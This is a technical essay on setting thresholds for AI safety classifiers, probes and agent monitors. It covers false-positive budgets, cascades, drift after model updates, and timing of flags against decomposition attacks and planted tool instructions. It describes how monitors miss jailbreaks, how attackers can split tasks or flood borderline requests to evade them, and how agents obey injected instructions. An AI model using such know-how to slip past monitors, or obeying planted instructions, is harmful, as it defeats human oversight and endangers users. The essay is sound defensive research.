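Sharma and colleagues had two thresholds to set, one for the classifier that reads the request and one for the classifier that reads the answer. They tried combinations of the two and kept the pair that caught the most attacks in a set of jailbreak attempts, subject to three limits on the false positives of the whole system:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more than the unguarded model on WildChat conversations with several turns
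- at most 5% on single-turn WildChat requests
- at most 5 percentage points more than the unguarded model on OR-Bench, a test of how often models refuse harmless requests

It makes sense to choose the two thresholds together because both classifiers' false blocks count toward the same limit. If the limit is 0.5% of multi-turn conversations and the request classifier wrongly blocks 0.4%, the answer classifier can add only 0.1 percentage points. The best split depends on which classifier catches more attacks per false alarm, and an operator who tunes them one at a time can miss it. But trying 50 settings for each classifier means comparing 2,500 pairs, and the best pair will have scored well partly by chance on the data used to pick it.

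The 5,000 Claude.ai conversations were a check on different traffic. Refusals there rose by 0.38 percentage points, far below the 5% limits and close to the strictest limit. The limits alone would have given an operator a poor idea of what users would experience.

The prototype that red-teamers attacked refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved version, which also covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had a false positive rate of about 1.74%. The 0.38% figure isn't directly comparable with either, because it comes from a system that covers only chemical weapons and uses a different written list of topics.

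New thresholds can't explain the fall from 44% to 1.74% by themselves. On a sample of the red-teamers' attacks, the improved version also let fewer through, and moving along one ROC curve can't reduce both kinds of error. The researchers had also expanded the list of permitted topics and trained on more varied data. In a separate experiment, adding training examples of permitted topics raised the share of attacks caught by over 40%. (The red-teamers had not designed their attacks against the improved version, so its advantage may be smaller than it looks.)

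The 0.38% also needs an error bar. It corresponds to 19 conversations in 5,000, and the standard 95% interval is

0.38% ± 1.96 × √(0.0038 × 0.9962 / 5,000) = 0.38% ± 0.17%

or from 0.21% to 0.55%. Sharma and colleagues use this formula for their own error bars. It is slightly off for such a small count, and an exact calculation gives 0.23% to 0.59%. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, that is the difference between 23,000 and 59,000 extra refusals. The calculation treats the 19 as conversations that only the classifiers refused. If the model's own refusals varied between the two measurements, the uncertainty would be larger.

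Narrowing the interval to within 10% of the estimate takes about 384 false alarms. That means around 100,000 conversations at a false alarm rate of 0.38%, and nearly 800,000 at the 0.05% rate of Anthropic's later system. The 5,000 conversations came from free and paying users of Claude.ai. Even a larger sample of those users wouldn't show how often the classifiers would interrupt a company that sends chemistry documents through the API.

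### Google DeepMind's weighted error

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates instead of fixing a budget. False positives on ordinary harmless prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on hard harmless cases 2. The hard cases are innocent security questions that resemble attacks, such as asking how hackers carried out a well-known breach. The researchers wanted almost no false positives on ordinary traffic but would accept occasional ones on the hard cases. Their list of datasets includes hard cases for training and testing but not for choosing thresholds, so the weight of 2 seems to have affected only the final scores.

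The weighted sum gives the false positive rate ten times the weight of the miss rate. When attacks are rare, though, one miss still adds far more to the sum than one false alarm, because it changes its rate much more. Suppose 100 of 10 million prompts are attacks. One false alarm raises the false positive rate by 1/9,999,900, which adds 0.000005 to the weighted sum. One missed attack raises the miss rate by 1/100, which adds 0.05, as much as 10,000 false alarms.

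To make the weights match the costs of single errors, the operator has to include the base rate b:

weight on misses / weight on false positives = (cost of a miss / cost of a wrongful stop) × b / (1 − b)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful stop and 1 prompt in 100,000 is an attack, the ratio of the weight on misses to the weight on false positives should be 0.01. With a weight of 50 on ordinary false positives, the weight on misses should then be 0.5 instead of 5. The DeepMind weights may still be right for DeepMind, because a flag doesn't have to end in a refusal and a wrongful one could do little harm. But if 1 prompt in 1,000 were an attack, the same weights would imply that a miss is only 100 times as bad as a wrongful flag, so an operator who copies them also adopts an unstated assumption about how common attacks are.

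The researchers had first tried a weight of 1 on misses. They changed it because misses were extremely common, and published both sets of results. These are the figures for the probe they selected:

| Error | Weight of 1 on misses | Weight of 5 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Short harmless prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.37% | 1.23% |
| Innocent security questions flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
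| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 69.61% | 42.46% |

The heavier weight roughly tripled the false alarms and halved the misses on short attacks. Some of the change may come from the choice of probe, since the researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and used the weighted error to choose among the results. This is another reason to ignore the error on the data used for selection. They also estimate that random variation between training runs adds more uncertainty to a probe's error than the limited size of the test set does. An operator who retrains a probe therefore can't assume that the old threshold will fit.

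Kramár and colleagues also tried hard limits on false positives like Anthropic's and found the results confusing, because the measure changed abruptly. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a limit of 0.5%, a threshold that flags five of them is acceptable and one that flags six is not, even if it catches far more attacks. A weighted error changes smoothly, which helps when comparing many designs. But it doesn't limit false alarms, and a weak probe can get its best weighted score at a false-alarm rate that users would find intolerable. A hard limit seems safer for the final threshold of a live system, provided the sample is large enough that the choice doesn't depend on a single false alarm.

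The researchers deliberately chose thresholds using harmless prompts unrelated to coding, then tested them on coding prompts. This shows more realistically what happens when traffic changes, but an operator should set the threshold for live use on traffic as close as possible to what the system will receive.

### A high ranking score with no detections

Developers often summarise a classifier with the AUROC, the area under its ROC curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A classifier with a high AUROC can still be useless when few false alarms are acceptable. If 8% of harmless answers score above every harmful one and the rest score below every harmful one, the AUROC is 0.92. But any threshold that flags at most 5% of harmless answers would miss every harmful one.

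Gao's audit found something close to this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the text a tool returns to an AI agent. The monitors examined a 7-billion-parameter model just after it received the planted text and predicted whether it would carry out the instructions. The model attempted each case ten times, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the case. Gao set the thresholds on 100 harmless cases, froze them, and then used the test data once.

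A probe that averaged the model's activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 across single attempts. With a 5% budget, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the model had carried out the instructions at least once, and with a 10% budget it detected four. Zero out of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%, and Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance, so the audit labels the evidence insufficient. But even a 9% detection rate would be too low to justify deploying the probe as an alarm, despite its high AUROC.

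Other monitors in the same test exceeded their false-alarm limits. With thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, a probe that read only the last token flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%). A monitor that used only the visible text flagged 15 (20.0%), as did one that combined the text with the last-token probe, so the problem was not limited to probes. Gao calculates that 14 or more false alarms would occur only 0.17% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, so the test tasks probably differed from the calibration tasks in a way that raised the false-alarm rate.

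The choice of unit also affected the result. When Gao counted only the first attempt at each case and recalibrated, the text-only monitor flagged 8.8% of harmless cases and the combined monitor flagged 11.8%. These rates are imprecise because only 34 harmless cases remained, but a threshold that suits an agent with one attempt can't be reused for one that keeps retrying.

Two of Gao's other tests went better. A combined monitor for high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% at a 5% budget. A monitor that predicted whether a model would refuse a request had a lower AUROC, 0.935, but caught 72% at the same budget. In an exploratory run, training a refusal probe specifically for low false alarm rates reduced its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised the share caught at a 10% budget from 78% to 81%. A similar attempt at 5% cut the share caught from 72% to 57%. An operator choosing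 between classifiers should compare how much each one catches at the planned budget rather than their AUROCs.

The remaining test, on an agent that operates a web browser, had only 23 independent harmless units for calibration. That is too few to certify even a 10% budget, so Gao's procedure set the threshold at infinity and the monitor raised no alarms. Reporting its false positive rate as 0% would be accurate but misleading, because a monitor with that threshold can't flag harmful outputs either.

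All four tests are small or specialised, and Gao doesn't claim that they show how often monitors fail in general. The refusal test also has a common data flaw, because 207 of its 969 test requests had appeared in the training set. Removing them changed the results only slightly, but an operator can't count on that and should look for duplicates before treating a sample as fresh.

### Groups with more false alarms

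A budget set for all traffic can hide a much higher rate for some users. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry. The model itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers' 3.4% is about nine times what they added on general Claude.ai traffic, although the two samples come from different services.

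At these rates, if 1% of conversations are about chemistry, they account for about 9% of wrongful blocks. Someone who has 20 chemistry conversations a week would have a 50% chance of at least one wrongful block each week, compared with 7% for a typical user, assuming the risk in each conversation is independent.

The rate also rises with difficulty. The classifiers flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level collection. Professional chemists' questions probably fall between the two, so the people with the most legitimate use for detailed answers are the most likely to have them blocked. Sharma and colleagues attribute the problem to the limited ability of small classifiers. When they held the share of attacks caught at 20%, larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions.

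Gao found a similar concentration in the AgentDojo test. At the 5% budget, the text-only monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14.3% of those involving Slack, a workplace messaging service. The monitor raised only two false alarms, both in Slack tasks, so the 14.3% figure is very imprecise.

Under the cost rule, every group gets the same cut-off on a well-calibrated probability of harm, even if that leaves chemists with more false alarms. Separate thresholds could give all groups the same false positive rate, but they would weaken the classifier in chemistry, where people ask for chemical weapons. Better scores for the affected group avoid this trade-off. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives by finding the permitted topics that a classifier refused too often, adding them to the written list, and retraining.

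An operator who sets a limit for every group needs enough data from each. Certifying a limit of 0.1% for one group at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 harmless units. Certifying 20 groups this way would leave a substantial risk that at least one is over the limit. Keeping the total risk at 5% takes about 6,000 units per group, or 120,000 in all. Most operators will have to settle for certifying the overall rate and watching the groups for large differences.

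### When a threshold goes stale

These guarantees hold only if live traffic resembles the calibration sample. A new product, the start of a school term or a newly popular way of using the model can change harmless traffic within days. A shift towards longer answers also raises the false positive rate per answer.

An update to the guarded model can affect a probe even if users behave as before, because the probe reads numbers inside the model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on several open models, then updated the models without changing the probes. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, mostly did no harm. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, often made the probes unreliable. Probes for private information degraded most, while probes for whether the model refuses or complies remained comparatively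 reliable.

Duan recommends rechecking every probe after fine-tuning by default. The damage was predictable from features available before deployment, so an operator with many probes can start with the ones most likely to fail. To repair a probe, Duan suggests realigning it with the updated model, which requires no new labels. The operator should then choose a new threshold. If only 1 answer in 2,000 used to cross the old one, even a small shift in all the scores can multiply the number that do. A separate classifier that reads only the text is less vulnerable to fine-tuning, but it also needs checking if the new model writes longer or more technical answers.

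Between updates, several signs suggest that a threshold no longer fits.

| Sign | Possible cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The system flags a larger share of answers | New harmless uses, longer answers or an attack | Read a random sample of the flagged answers |
| The system flags a smaller share | A model update has weakened the probe | Rescore a stored set of harmful answers |
| Ordinary scores drift, but few cross the threshold | A change in the model, the classifier or the traffic | Compare the median and the top 1% with the calibration sample |
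| Reviewers overturn more stops | A group of users with unusual but harmless requests | Break down the stops by topic, language and product |

The share of flagged answers is the easiest measure to watch, because it is close to the false positive rate when harm is rare. Operators can detect a problem sooner when volume is higher. If 0.05% of answers are flagged, a service with 10 million answers a day has about 5,000 flags, and that number typically varies by about 70 by chance. A 10% rise stands out within a day, although the operator also has to allow for differences between weekdays and weekends. A service with 10,000 answers a day has about five flags. It could notice a doubling in two days or so, but would need roughly six months to be sure of a 10% rise.

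The share of answers flagged can stay nearly the same even if the classifier stops catching harm. If 1 answer in 100,000 is harmful, a probe that stopped detecting harm would lose only about 95 of its 5,000 daily flags. The operator therefore needs to rescore a stored set of harmful answers, along with newly discovered attacks. For a probe, this means running the stored text through the updated model, because activations saved from the old model wouldn't show whether the probe still works on the new one.

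A service with 10 million answers a day needs less than a minute to produce the 5,990 harmless answers required for recalibration at a 0.05% budget, though the sample should cover at least a week so that it includes different kinds of users. A company with 200 answers a day would need a month, and might do better with a looser budget that it can verify.

Operators shouldn't fully automate changes to the threshold. If the system raises its threshold whenever it flags too many answers, a wave of real attacks will make it less sensitive just when it should be catching more. An attacker could also cause this deliberately by sending many borderline requests. Before raising the threshold, people should read a random sample of the flagged answers to confirm that the increase in flags comes from harmless ones.

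## Sending doubtful cases to a slower check

With a single threshold, the system blocks an answer that scores just above it and passes one that scores just below, although the two are almost equally suspicious. In a cascade, a fast classifier scores every answer. The system passes answers that score below a lower threshold, blocks those above an upper one, and sends the rest to a slower, more accurate classifier.

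### Where the two thresholds go

The cost rule for a single look extends to this choice. Let p be the probability of harm given the cheap score, and let a miss be as bad as C wrongful stops. The slower check costs k each time, in computing and waiting. It misses a share m of the harmful answers it receives and wrongly stops a share f of the harmless ones. Measured in wrongful stops, the expected costs are

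pass: p × C

block: 1 − p

check: k + p × m × C + (1 − p) × f

Checking is cheaper than passing when

p > (k + f) / (C × (1 − m) + f)

and cheaper than blocking when

p < (1 − f − k) / (1 − f + m × C)

The table uses C = 1,000 and f = 1%.

| Slower check | Pass below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 5%, costs 0.001 of a wrongful stop | 0.0012% | 1.9% |
| Misses 5%, costs half a wrongful stop | 0.054% | 0.96% |
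| Misses 1%, costs 0.001 of a wrongful stop | 0.0011% | 9.0% |

The 0.1% cut-off for a single look lies inside all three bands. When the slower check uses few resources, the lower threshold is barely above a base rate of 1 in 100,000, so almost any answer more suspicious than average is worth sending to it. The upper threshold depends mostly on how often the slower check misses harm, because blocking without that check makes sense only if the check might wrongly clear a harmful answer.

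The formulas assume that m and f are the same whatever score the faster check gave. In practice, both classifiers may misclassify the same text, so an operator should measure the slower check's error rates on answers that the faster one has escalated.

### Why the first stage can flag so much more

If a classifier's flag blocks the output directly, the classifier alone must stay within the false-alarm budget. If the flag only triggers another check, a false flag uses some computing and perhaps adds a short wait, so the operator can set the threshold much lower.

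Suppose a probe's scores for harmless and harmful exchanges follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the average for harmful exchanges is three standard deviations higher. If the probe blocks alone and may stop only 0.05% of harmless exchanges, it catches 39% of harmful ones. If it may escalate 5.5% of harmless exchanges, it flags 92% of harmful ones. If a slower classifier then confirms 95% of those, the cascade catches 87% of harmful exchanges, more than double the probe's rate alone. To keep the share of harmless exchanges blocked at 0.05%, the slower classifier can block only one in 110 of the harmless exchanges it receives.

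That is hard because those exchanges are the harmless ones that look most dangerous. A classifier that wrongly stops 0.1% of ordinary traffic would stop only 0.0055% of all traffic in this cascade if its errors were independent of the probe's, but they will probably be concentrated among the escalated cases. The cascade also can't catch the 8% of harmful exchanges that the probe passes, however good the slower classifier is.

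### Anthropic's production system

Anthropic developed its current cascade in steps. Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the previous system's separate request and answer classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. They did this because some answers look harmless without the prompt. The exchange classifier was more robust but cost 50% more to run.

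They then put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one and set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal test sets. The small classifier escalated about 10% of traffic. It used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one, but because it ran on every exchange, it accounted for about 77% of the total compute. A probe was the obvious replacement because it uses almost no compute.

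In the production system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

No probe score is high enough to block an exchange on its own, but the weighted score has a similar effect because a high probe score is hard for the classifier to outweigh. If the system blocked whenever the final score was above zero (an assumption for this example), an exchange with a probe logit of +1 would need a classifier logit of −1.2 or lower to clear. With a probe logit of +6, it would need −7.3 or lower.

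Keeping the probe's score helps because the probe and the classifier make the same errors less often than two separate classifiers do. On the roughly 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, combining the two scores let fewer attacks through than using either alone. The researchers chose the weights on the same attacks they used to report that result, which biases it in the combination's favor, but equal weights did nearly as well.

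Their comparison of the four systems counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Cost, with last generation = 100 | Live traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
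| Cascade with a small classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Production cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Removing the small classifier's share of the cost, which is 77%, reduces the total from 27.8 to 6.4. Escalating 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% reduces it further to 3.5.

The refusal figures are less flattering to the production system. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, it would refuse about 5,000, compared with 3,600 for the cascade before it. Anthropic's public summary describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the comparison there is with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues measured for a different system. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third. (The conference abstract by Cunningham and colleagues gives 0.036%, which belongs to the cascade without the probe.)

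The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the newer systems. If the production cascade were as vulnerable as the previous one, red-teamers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none nearly half the time. Even at the last generation's rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together provide better evidence of an improvement over the last generation, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries against its 13 in 695,000. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large in the newer systems' favour would arise about one time in 20.

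The conditions also changed between tests. For both cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. Those changes probably made attacks easier to find, so the real improvement could be larger than the table suggests. However, while nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions against the cascade with a small classifier, experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

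### What shadow deployment can establish

The production system's 0.05% comes from its month of shadow deployment. Shadow deployment is a good way to learn how many exchanges a cascade will escalate and refuse, since real users ask things that no test set contains. It also shows how much computing capacity the second stage will need. If the cascade escalates 5.5% of 10 million exchanges a day, the second stage must run 550,000 checks, or about six a second on average and more at busy times.

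Shadow deployment can't measure the miss rate, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges passed unflagged. It also can't show how people respond to refusals, because the system blocks nothing. In live use, an ordinary user may rephrase a blocked question and trigger a second refusal, while an attacker may use refusals to work out what gets through. Shadow deployment also leaves the delivery software untested, including whether the stream stops after a flag.

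The 0.05% figure also covers only one model and one month, December, which includes holidays. Heavier use by universities and laboratories at other times of year could raise it. The difference between 0.050% and 0.036% in the table may partly reflect different weeks and different guarded models.

### Google DeepMind's cascade

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with both thresholds on prompts about cyberattacks. The probe classifies a prompt when its score is very low or very high, and a Gemini model with a written instruction classifies the rest. A simple version defers every prompt whose score is within a fixed distance of the probe's usual threshold. The better version sets the two thresholds separately, so the range of deferred scores can extend further on one side.

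On the weighted error that they also used to set thresholds, the selected probe scored 2.64% alone and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04% alone. Deferring about 8% of cases to Flash produced a lower error than either. A mixture can beat both of its parts because they fail on different prompts:

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent security questions flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.41% | 8.74% |
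| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Beyond the best setting, sending more cases to Flash raised the error again. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was also a worse second stage than Flash at every cost, even though the calculation excluded the cost of its reasoning. So a larger model isn't always a better judge of doubtful cases.

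The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. Kramár and colleagues also picked the best settings from curves drawn from the test data. They don't think this is a problem because they varied only one parameter, but it will make the lowest point on each curve look a little lower than it really is. The evidence for the cost saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy. They report that a cascade can match or beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, which would mean deferring about 2% of prompts if every prompt cost the same to check.

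The paper reports that Google has deployed probes in Gemini based on this research, but it doesn't report the same for the cascade. This cascade checks prompts, so its second check can finish before the answer starts, which delays the first word but doesn't interrupt the answer.

### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a fast first-stage filter that decides only whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If any of several topic classifiers flags the conversation, a language model trained to reason about safety compares the content with a list of threats and blocks what it rates as high risk.

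A filter of this kind escalates a chemist's routine question as readily as an attacker's, so the reasoning model alone has to tell them apart. The advantage is that an attacker has to disguise the subject, not just the harmful purpose, to avoid the second check. Anthropic's probe looks for harmful exchanges directly, which should escalate fewer harmless questions from specialists but may miss harmful exchanges that don't resemble its training examples.

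OpenAI measured how much the complete system catches on deliberately difficult examples:

| Subject | Prompts caught | Answers caught | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

These figures come without a false positive rate, so we can't tell how often the system flags harmless conversations. If "overall" means that the system caught either the prompt or the answer, and the two kinds of miss were independent, the overall rates would be 98.7% and 94.9%. The cybersecurity result is far below that, which suggests that the system often misses the answer when it has missed the prompt, and that a second look at the same conversation adds less than one might hope.

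In outside testing, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Its testers could read the monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' verdicts, which an ordinary attacker can't. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expects more.

OpenAI kept the same design for its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the previous family. It also refused more harmless requests, 4.7% compared with 1%. These rates include the model's own refusals, so they don't isolate the effect of the monitors.

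### What happens to the answer during the second check

While the slower classifier works, the service can let the answer continue, pause it, or rely on text it was already holding back. Cunningham and colleagues don't specify which of these Anthropic does. For higher-risk uses of OpenAI's Astra, classifiers that read the model's activations can pause the answer, and a separate check then decides whether to block or resume it.

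Neither company says how long its second check takes. The table compares a half-second check, plausible for a small classifier, with a five-second check, which a model that writes out its reasoning might need. The guarded model writes 50 tokens a second, and the probe escalates 5.5% of exchanges.

| During the check | Harmful tokens shown after the flag, 0.5 s check | Same, 5 s check | Who waits |
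|---|---|---|---|
| The answer continues | 25 | 250 | Nobody |
| The display pauses | 0 | 0 | The 5.5% of users whose exchanges the probe escalates |
| A hold-back covers the check | 0 | 0 | Every user |

For a quick check on harmful instructions, letting the answer continue may be acceptable, since the user receives only 25 tokens during the check, about 6% of a 400-token procedure. During a five-second check, the user would receive more than 60% of it. Pausing the answer prevents this. Averaged over all users, a five-second pause adds 0.28 seconds of delay, compared with five seconds for a hold-back of the same length.

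The cost rule strongly favours pausing escalated exchanges. If 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful and the probe escalates 92 of them among 550,000, about one escalated exchange in 6,000 is harmful. In a harmful exchange, each further second of display would show an eighth of a 400-token procedure, which does as much harm as 125 wrongful stops. If the slower check catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives, a pause is worthwhile as long as a wrongful stop is at least as bad as 50 seconds of waiting. Under similar assumptions, holding text back for everyone was worthwhile only if a wrongful stop was at least as bad as 21 minutes of waiting.

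A pause can be less noticeable if the model keeps generating text during it, because the service can then release the cleared text all at once. If the answer includes tool calls, the software also has to wait for the check before running them.

The operator also needs a rule for when to recheck an answer that the slower classifier has cleared. If the probe's score stays high, the probe could escalate the answer again at the next token, and the user would see the answer keep pausing. Rechecking only after, say, another 50 tokens or a clear rise in the score would prevent this. It would also give the slower classifier fewer chances to stop a harmless answer by mistake.

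### When a person can do the second check

A person is too slow to judge a live chat answer, since a 600-token answer takes 12 seconds to write. Human review would also take too many people. At two minutes a case, 550,000 escalations a day would need about 2,300 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. The 5,000 exchanges that the full cascade flags would need about 21, but those reviewers would spend most of their time on harmless cases, and people searching for something rare tend to overlook it.

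Human review is more useful when the harm takes longer than the review. OpenAI may send an account to manual review once the account reaches a risk threshold, and can then restrict or ban it. OpenAI expects that creating a serious biological threat would require repeated, tailored troubleshooting, and that serious help with a cyberattack would take dozens to hundreds of turns. A day-long review could interrupt a project that lasts weeks, but an agent might get through hundreds of turns in an afternoon, before the review is finished.

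For agents, OpenAI runs another monitor that looks for actions the user did not authorise. It runs alongside the agent instead of holding up each action, and OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before it intervenes. When it detects something serious, it can pause the conversation, and in some products the user can then read an explanation and decide whether to resume. The user is well placed to decide because they gave the agent its instructions, but their review offers no protection if they are the attacker.

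Inside the company, the monitoring system for Astra alerts staff who can stop a workload. A response within ten minutes is fast enough if an agent would need hours to do damage, but too slow for a command that deletes data in a second, unless the software holds the command until someone answers. If each approval takes ten minutes, an agent that works for an hour between such commands would spend about a seventh of its time waiting, and one that works for only ten seconds between them would spend nearly all of its time waiting.

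## Misuse spread over many turns, agent steps or accounts

A slower check or a human reviewer helps only if the text being checked shows the harm, and in some misuse no single piece of text does. A person who wants to steal from a company can ask an AI agent to find the staff login page, then draft an email from the IT department, then open an email account. Each request looks like office work. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) calls this a decomposition attack, because the requests together achieve a harmful goal that no single one achieves. The latest request alone gives a monitor little evidence of the attack, but the whole conversation may give it plenty.

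When misuse is spread over many turns, agent steps or accounts, the waiting period has to be counted in messages, actions or conversations instead of tokens. In each step, an agent typically writes a sentence about what it will do next, makes a tool call and receives the result. Waiting for one more step adds almost no delay for the user, but that step may send data that nobody can retrieve.

Checking earlier messages again also takes more computation. If a run has 30 messages of equal length, a monitor that rereads everything after each message reads 465 messages, compared with 30 for one that reads each message once. Even a complete record of one conversation may not be enough. A main agent can hand each part of a task to a different helper agent, and Pramod and colleagues point out that the main agent's record is then the natural place to watch, since it contains all the parts. If a person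 sends the parts from several accounts, no single record contains them all unless the operator can connect the accounts.

### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues, who work at the University of Oxford, built a benchmark of about 6,200 agent transcripts to test when monitors raise the alarm as well as whether they do:

| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Tasks split into innocent-looking parts | 582 harmful, 583 harmless |
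| The same harmful tasks with unrelated harmless requests mixed in | 582 harmful |
| Runs in which a tool returns a planted instruction | 1,881 where the agent obeys it, 947 where it doesn't |
| Copies of harmful split-up runs that end with the agent refusing | 1,644 |

The split-up tasks have 3 to 13 parts. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote nearly all the agents' messages and made up the tools' replies, so no agent acted on a real system.

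For each harmful run, the researchers define a harm window that opens at the first message in which the agent commits to something harmful and closes at the tool call that carries out the overall goal. In one 72-message run, the agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, but the window opens at message 25, when it commits to sending the email. The agent then collects employees' passwords, logs in to the company's portal, and sends financial data to the attacker at message 68, which closes the window. The median window is 10 messages for split-up tasks but only 2 for planted instructions, where the agent announces the harmful action and then takes it.

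The interval metric gives a monitor credit for a harmful run only if its first flag falls inside this window. In the example, a first flag at message 14 is too early and one at message 71 is too late. A first flag at message 67 earns the same credit as one at message 25, even though the agent has stolen and used the passwords by message 67. An operator who cares about that damage would also need to know where in the window the flag fell.

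*StepSafe* (2026) instead measures timing by the distance between the first intervention and the irreversible harmful action. It does so because the start of a window depends on a subjective judgment of when the evidence is sufficient, while the harmful action has a definite position. Its test runs also have few actions before the harm, which leaves little room for a flag to be far too early. The start of the window matters more in the Oxford benchmark's split-up runs, which average about 30 messages.

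### Good detection with poor timing

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen are different prompts for a general language model, which returns a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Two use the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 with different lists of policies, and one uses another safety classifier, Qwen3Guard. The researchers let each monitor flag up to 10% of harmless runs. That is a loose limit, but at 2% the three main prompts had a usable threshold in only one of six tests (each prompt on two kinds of attack, with Gemma 4 as the monitor).

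These are the results for four of the prompts on split-up tasks, again with Gemma 4 as the monitor:

| What the monitor judges | AUROC | Harmful runs flagged | First flag in window, best threshold | First flag in window, threshold fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| The tasks as a whole, from the full conversation | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 3.8% |
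| The agent's latest action, given the full conversation | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 21.4% |
| Suspicious quotes that a first model call picks out | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 37.8% |

The monitor with the highest AUROC, which someone choosing by the usual scores would pick, has the worst timing. It flags nearly every harmful run, but with a threshold fixed in advance, its first flag falls in the window in fewer than 1 in 25 runs.

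The monitor that reads only the latest message does surprisingly well on attacks that are meant to be undetectable from any one message. One reason is that the attack is split across the user's requests, but the monitor reads the agent's side, where logging in with stolen passwords looks bad without any context. Gemma 4's prompt also included the attacker's goal when it wrote the runs, and it sometimes had the agent act on that goal early. The researchers removed the goal from the prompt for 50 runs and found that one monitor performed about as well as before, so including it probably didn't inflate the scores much. A real agent that hasn't detected the attacker's goal might still leave fewer clues.

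The last two columns differ because of how the researchers chose the threshold. The "best threshold" column uses the threshold that gives the best timing on the test runs themselves, within the 10% budget. For the last column, they set the threshold on 58 separate harmless runs and kept it fixed. When they repeated this with 500 random choices of the harmless runs, the share of first flags in the window averaged about 12 percentage points lower than with the best threshold, while the share of harmful runs flagged barely changed. The monitor that judges the latest action averaged 26.0%, below the 32.7% for the one that reads a single message.

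Fifty-eight runs are also too few for a stable threshold. When Qwen3.6 replaced Gemma 4 as the monitor, the quote-based method's threshold was so strict that it flagged only 1.3% of harmless runs and missed 45.8% of harmful ones.

Results were very different for planted instructions. With a threshold fixed in advance, the monitor that judges the agent's latest action raised its first flag within the window in 94.0% of harmful runs, and the window is usually only two messages long. The monitor that judges the tasks as a whole had an AUROC of 0.52, close to guessing, and no threshold brought its false positive rate below 63%. The planted instruction also appears in the harmless runs, so a monitor that reacts to alarming text flags runs whether or not the agent obeys. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard have no category for these attacks. Llama Guard 4 caught about half of them and Qwen3Guard about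 a quarter.

### Why the first flags come early

Almost all the mistimed flags on split-up tasks came too early. With fixed thresholds, each of the main monitors raised its first flag late in at most 3% of harmful runs, while the one that judges the latest action flagged 74% of harmful runs before the window opened. On this metric, the monitors should wait longer.

But an early flag can be justified. The researchers examined 21 early flags, and 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive email or searching for a target's passwords, which their labelling rules exclude from the window. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the labels were late, and one had no basis. An operator might well want to know about a deceptive draft before the agent sends it. If the window opens four messages earlier, the quote-based monitor's share of well-timed first flags rises from 37.8% to 57.5%.

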